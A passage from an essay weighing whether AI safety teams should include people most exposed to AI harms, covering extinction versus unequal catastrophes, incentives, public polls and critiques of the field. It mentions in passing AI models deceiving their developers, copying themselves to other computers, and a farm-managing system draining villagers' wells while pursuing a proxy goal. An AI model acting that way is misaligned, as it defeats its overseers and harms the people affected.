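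The objection about legitimacy is persuasive for many product decisions. A company doesn't need a public vote to make its chatbot more cheerful. The objection is less persuasive when a public authority uses AI to decide who gets housing or whom the police should question, because people can't switch to another provider and they can lose their homes or their freedom because of a mistake.

Existing institutions can also do some things that panels of volunteers can't. The European Parliament's ban on nudification tools applies even to companies that would never have consulted the people their tools target. Legislators can impose fines and, unlike the participants in a Polis vote, are elected and can be voted out. Himmelreich is right that a new panel could duplicate this work or distract from it. But legislators took about nine years to act on sexualised fake images, and a Nigerian user can't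 vote for the governments with the most power over American AI companies. A company's own process may be the only one open to her before something goes wrong.

His concern about resources applies most strongly to affected people. A woman who spends her evenings appealing a benefit decision may not want to attend six meetings about the software that made it. If only people with free time come, the process could favour those who need it least. Fees, childcare and remote meetings would help, and claimants could pay an adviser to do the routine work. Even so, a company would have to reserve this effort for serious harms that its own staff would struggle to detect.

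The American constitution illustrates moral blind spots. Participants said a lot about honesty and fairness, but the principles that mentioned people in poorer countries did not make their final list. A company could prevent this by treating some protections as fixed and asking participants only how to apply or extend them. Similarly, patients can help redesign a medical trial but can't vote to abolish informed consent.

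Himmelreich would rather make the public bodies that govern AI more democratic than have companies hold more consultations, but the two are compatible. A regulator could require a company that sells benefits software to let claimants choose some of the tests, to publish the results and to answer claimants' objections before release. Claimants would contribute what they know, the regulator could enforce the requirement, and voters could hold the government responsible if the regulator failed to do so.

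## Does the argument hold for catastrophes that would reach everyone?

Benefit claimants and Hausa speakers face risks that most safety workers don't, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill a researcher in London along with a market trader in Lagos. The complaint that a safety team has no exposed members therefore doesn't apply to human extinction.

Defenders of the current workforce can also argue that a weak appointment could do real harm, because only about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety by McAleese's count. Suppose one candidate is better than another at telling whether a model is deceiving its developers. The trader in Lagos has as much reason as anyone to want the better candidate hired, wherever she grew up. Choosing the other candidate because of her background would make the trader less safe.

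This objection is right about extinction, so the argument's first premise is false in that case. Most of the incentive version fails too, because safety workers who try to prevent extinction are protecting themselves and their families. The knowledge version still holds in part, because although nobody has lived through an extinction, many people have lived through epidemics, coups and wars that could be steps towards one. The legitimacy version is unaffected. A driver isn't entitled to choose the speed without asking his passengers just because he would die in the same crash.

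However, exposure doesn't guarantee effort, even when the harm is extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 US voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, so about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Something other than exposure must explain why a few people devote their careers to the problem.

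### Catastrophes with survivors

Most catastrophes would not kill everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset.

 

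In a catastrophe short of extinction, people's exposure can vary a great deal. Suppose an engineered virus killed 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. If everyone faced the same risk, it would kill about 11 of McAleese's 1,100 safety workers. If good hospitals, savings and jobs they could do from home cut their risk by 90%, it would kill about one. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated the public as generally more vulnerable than AI developers.

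In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise researchers of existential risk for neglecting such differences. They say the field concentrates on hazards, such as a virus or an advanced AI system, and asks whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster planners also study who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are and whether the response could make things worse. A moderate shock can become a catastrophe if it hits a society whose hospitals or food supply are already failing.

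The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 shows what exposed people can contribute. It killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In August 2014 Liberia's government ordered the cremation of Ebola victims in the capital because the bodies were infectious. But cremation violated local custom, and some families hid sick relatives or buried the dead in secret. Response teams later worked with religious leaders and anthropologists on safe burials that families would accept. A planner in Geneva with excellent models of transmission could easily have missed this problem. The anthropologists, though, had learned about the customs by studying them, so a team could get much of this knowledge without choosing its members for their exposure to the disease.

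The knowledge matters less the faster a catastrophe moves. Understanding funerals would not help if an AI system could kill everyone within a day.

### Who gains from speed

People who share a danger equally may not share the rewards of taking it equally. Suppose an engineer's shares in an AI company would rise by $2 million if it released a model a year early, and the early release would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the added risk to her own life at about $13,000. If she considered only herself, she would favour the release, although the expected death toll would be about 8 million. Counting ten relatives as highly as herself would raise the $13,000 to about $143,000, still far less than she would gain.

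This means part of the incentive version of the argument holds even for extinction, but it gives no reason to recruit by background, because a former benefit claimant with the same shares would face the same temptation. Companies could instead pay safety staff in cash rather than shares, or give people without shares the power to delay a release.

Many safety workers hold no shares, and few people care only about themselves. But safety workers outside AI companies have incentives too, since grants depend on donors believing the danger is serious. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who fear that colleagues worried about powerful AI may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. It also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

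### How much risk is acceptable?

In 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists the laboratories consulted, and that these criteria "may be unrepresentative of general opinion". Shared exposure didn't answer this objection, because scientists who would have died with everyone else could still have disagreed with the public about how much risk to accept.

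People can reasonably disagree about a risk they share equally. Suppose faster AI development would bring a cure for a cancer two years sooner but add a 1% chance of extinction. A patient who would otherwise die next year might gain ten years of life. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her would lose about seven months on average. Technical skill can help estimate the chance of extinction, but it can't determine whose preference should prevail.

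Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate on and approve proposals for reducing existential risk, since citizens will bear the consequences. They also argue that democratic groups make better judgements, citing Hong and Page's work on diverse problem solvers. That work is too abstract to support such a broad conclusion. Their case is stronger for questions of value, because an assembly can have a claim to decide which risks its members should bear even if experts predict those risks better.

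In practice, an assembly would struggle to separate the two questions. If one expert put the risk at 5% and another at 95%, the assembly's decision might depend mostly on which expert it believed.

### The people who set the priorities

Estimates among the field's leaders do vary that much. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed its participants, 59 of whom allowed publication of their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Disempowerment can mean that people survive but lose control of their future, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so the median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

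The answers also complicate the claim that posts should go to whoever is technically best. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States were among the most popular choices. The question was about extra resources, so the answers don't mean that technical work is unimportant. But persuading legislators in Brasília or Abuja may require different abilities from studying a model's internal workings.

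Seventy-three percent of respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Exposure to that catastrophe would be very unequal. The rulers and their friends would benefit, while dissidents and unpopular minorities would probably suffer first. A journalist who has worked under a dictatorship may know how officials pressure a phone company or recruit informers, and could suggest tests that a researcher from California wouldn't.

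In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community's central ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examine four activities that spread and sustain these ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their opening example, a student joins a campus group, reads a book on superintelligence and the community's forums, and then takes a job building language models. The community has shaped her view of the problem, her choice of career and the research she reads.

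Shared assumptions have advantages. According to Transformer, researchers who know one another can exchange ideas and fill posts quickly, which matters if the danger is close. But Transformer also reports that the field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London and has a small group of funders. One of them, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has provided more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. In such a field, a mistaken idea could attract money and recruits for years before anyone outside challenged it.

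At the Stanford workshop that Lazar helped to organise, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that the formal arguments for worrying about AI also support involving more people, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Those arguments concern systems that pursue a measurable substitute for what people want. Suppose a powerful system manages a region's farms and its designers tell it to maximise crops and minimise costs. If nobody mentions the villagers' wells, it may drain them to water the fields. The villagers could have named the missing goal. But no group could list everything that matters, so engineers would also need to build systems that people can correct.

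### The dispute over the field's origins

Gebru and Torres make a harsher criticism in a 2024 paper, arguing that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism and longtermism. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists persist, and that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

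Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that people can hold one of these beliefs without the others, such as fearing advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. The label also covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may find strange, such as that the world will soon change greatly, but thinks the main disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't.

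Brennan is right that an idea's history can't show whether it is true. Researchers can test whether a model deceives people regardless of what anyone believed in 1920. A person can also want to prevent the deaths of everyone now alive without valuing distant generations. But the disagreement is also about values. Many people would call it a success if humanity lived sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, but Cremer and Kemp point out that one influential definition would count that future as an existential catastrophe.

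The charge that companies use "safety" to avoid accountability doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Investigators could test it by checking whether companies that announce new research on catastrophic risk also cut staff who handle complaints from current users, as Lazar and Nelson say some did.

### People whom nobody can hire

Future generations have a great deal at stake in some catastrophes, but no company can recruit or consult them. A permanent dictatorship could harm people born two centuries from now. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

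Only a proxy can represent people who are not yet born. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more priority to costly long-term projects than residents who planned from the present. An AI company could ask some of its reviewers to do the same before a major release.

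But future people can't correct or dismiss their proxies. One proxy might demand rapid progress so that more people can live, while another demands caution, and neither can ask future people which they would prefer. The problem would be worse if proxies had one vote for each future person, because the living would then lose every disagreement with them. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity stays on Earth, more than a million for every person alive today.

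No one alive has experienced the distant future, so the knowledge version of the argument gives nobody a special claim to this role. People who have inherited the results of earlier decisions may come closest. Marshall Islanders, for example, still live with the effects of US nuclear tests that ended in 1958.

### Do people outside the field share the fear?

Many people outside the field also worry about extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In a Politico poll of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, 55% to 65% of respondents in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate,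 as reported in Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*.

Poll results depend heavily on wording, since far fewer people in Jain's poll called extinction "likely". They also depend on people's beliefs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Extinction would kill both groups, so a difference in exposure can't explain why liberals became more concerned and conservatives didn't.

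These polls come from rich Western countries. In 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup poll, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high worry in Western countries. People can feel positive about AI and still fear a catastrophe, so these results don't show how many Nigerians or Indonesians worry about extinction. But they make it risky to assume that the rest of the world would accept the same trade-offs as Americans.

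### When exposure should affect hiring

If a catastrophe would kill everyone before people could respond, every safeguard designer is exposed to it, so exposure is no reason to choose one over another. A company that needs someone to detect deception in a model, or to stop it from copying itself to other computers, should hire the most capable person it can find.

For an engineered pandemic, whether the argument holds depends on the task. Blocking instructions for making a virus mainly requires biologists and security experts. Speakers of Hausa or Zulu can find gaps that English speakers would miss, but their languages would make them useful whatever their exposure to the harm. Planning for an outbreak also requires people who know how families who no longer trust officials will behave when hospitals are full.

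Wars, authoritarian takeovers and long failures of electricity, payment systems or public services would hurt some people far more than others. Teams working on these risks have good reason to include people who have lived through similar events. But even a perfectly chosen team would have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.
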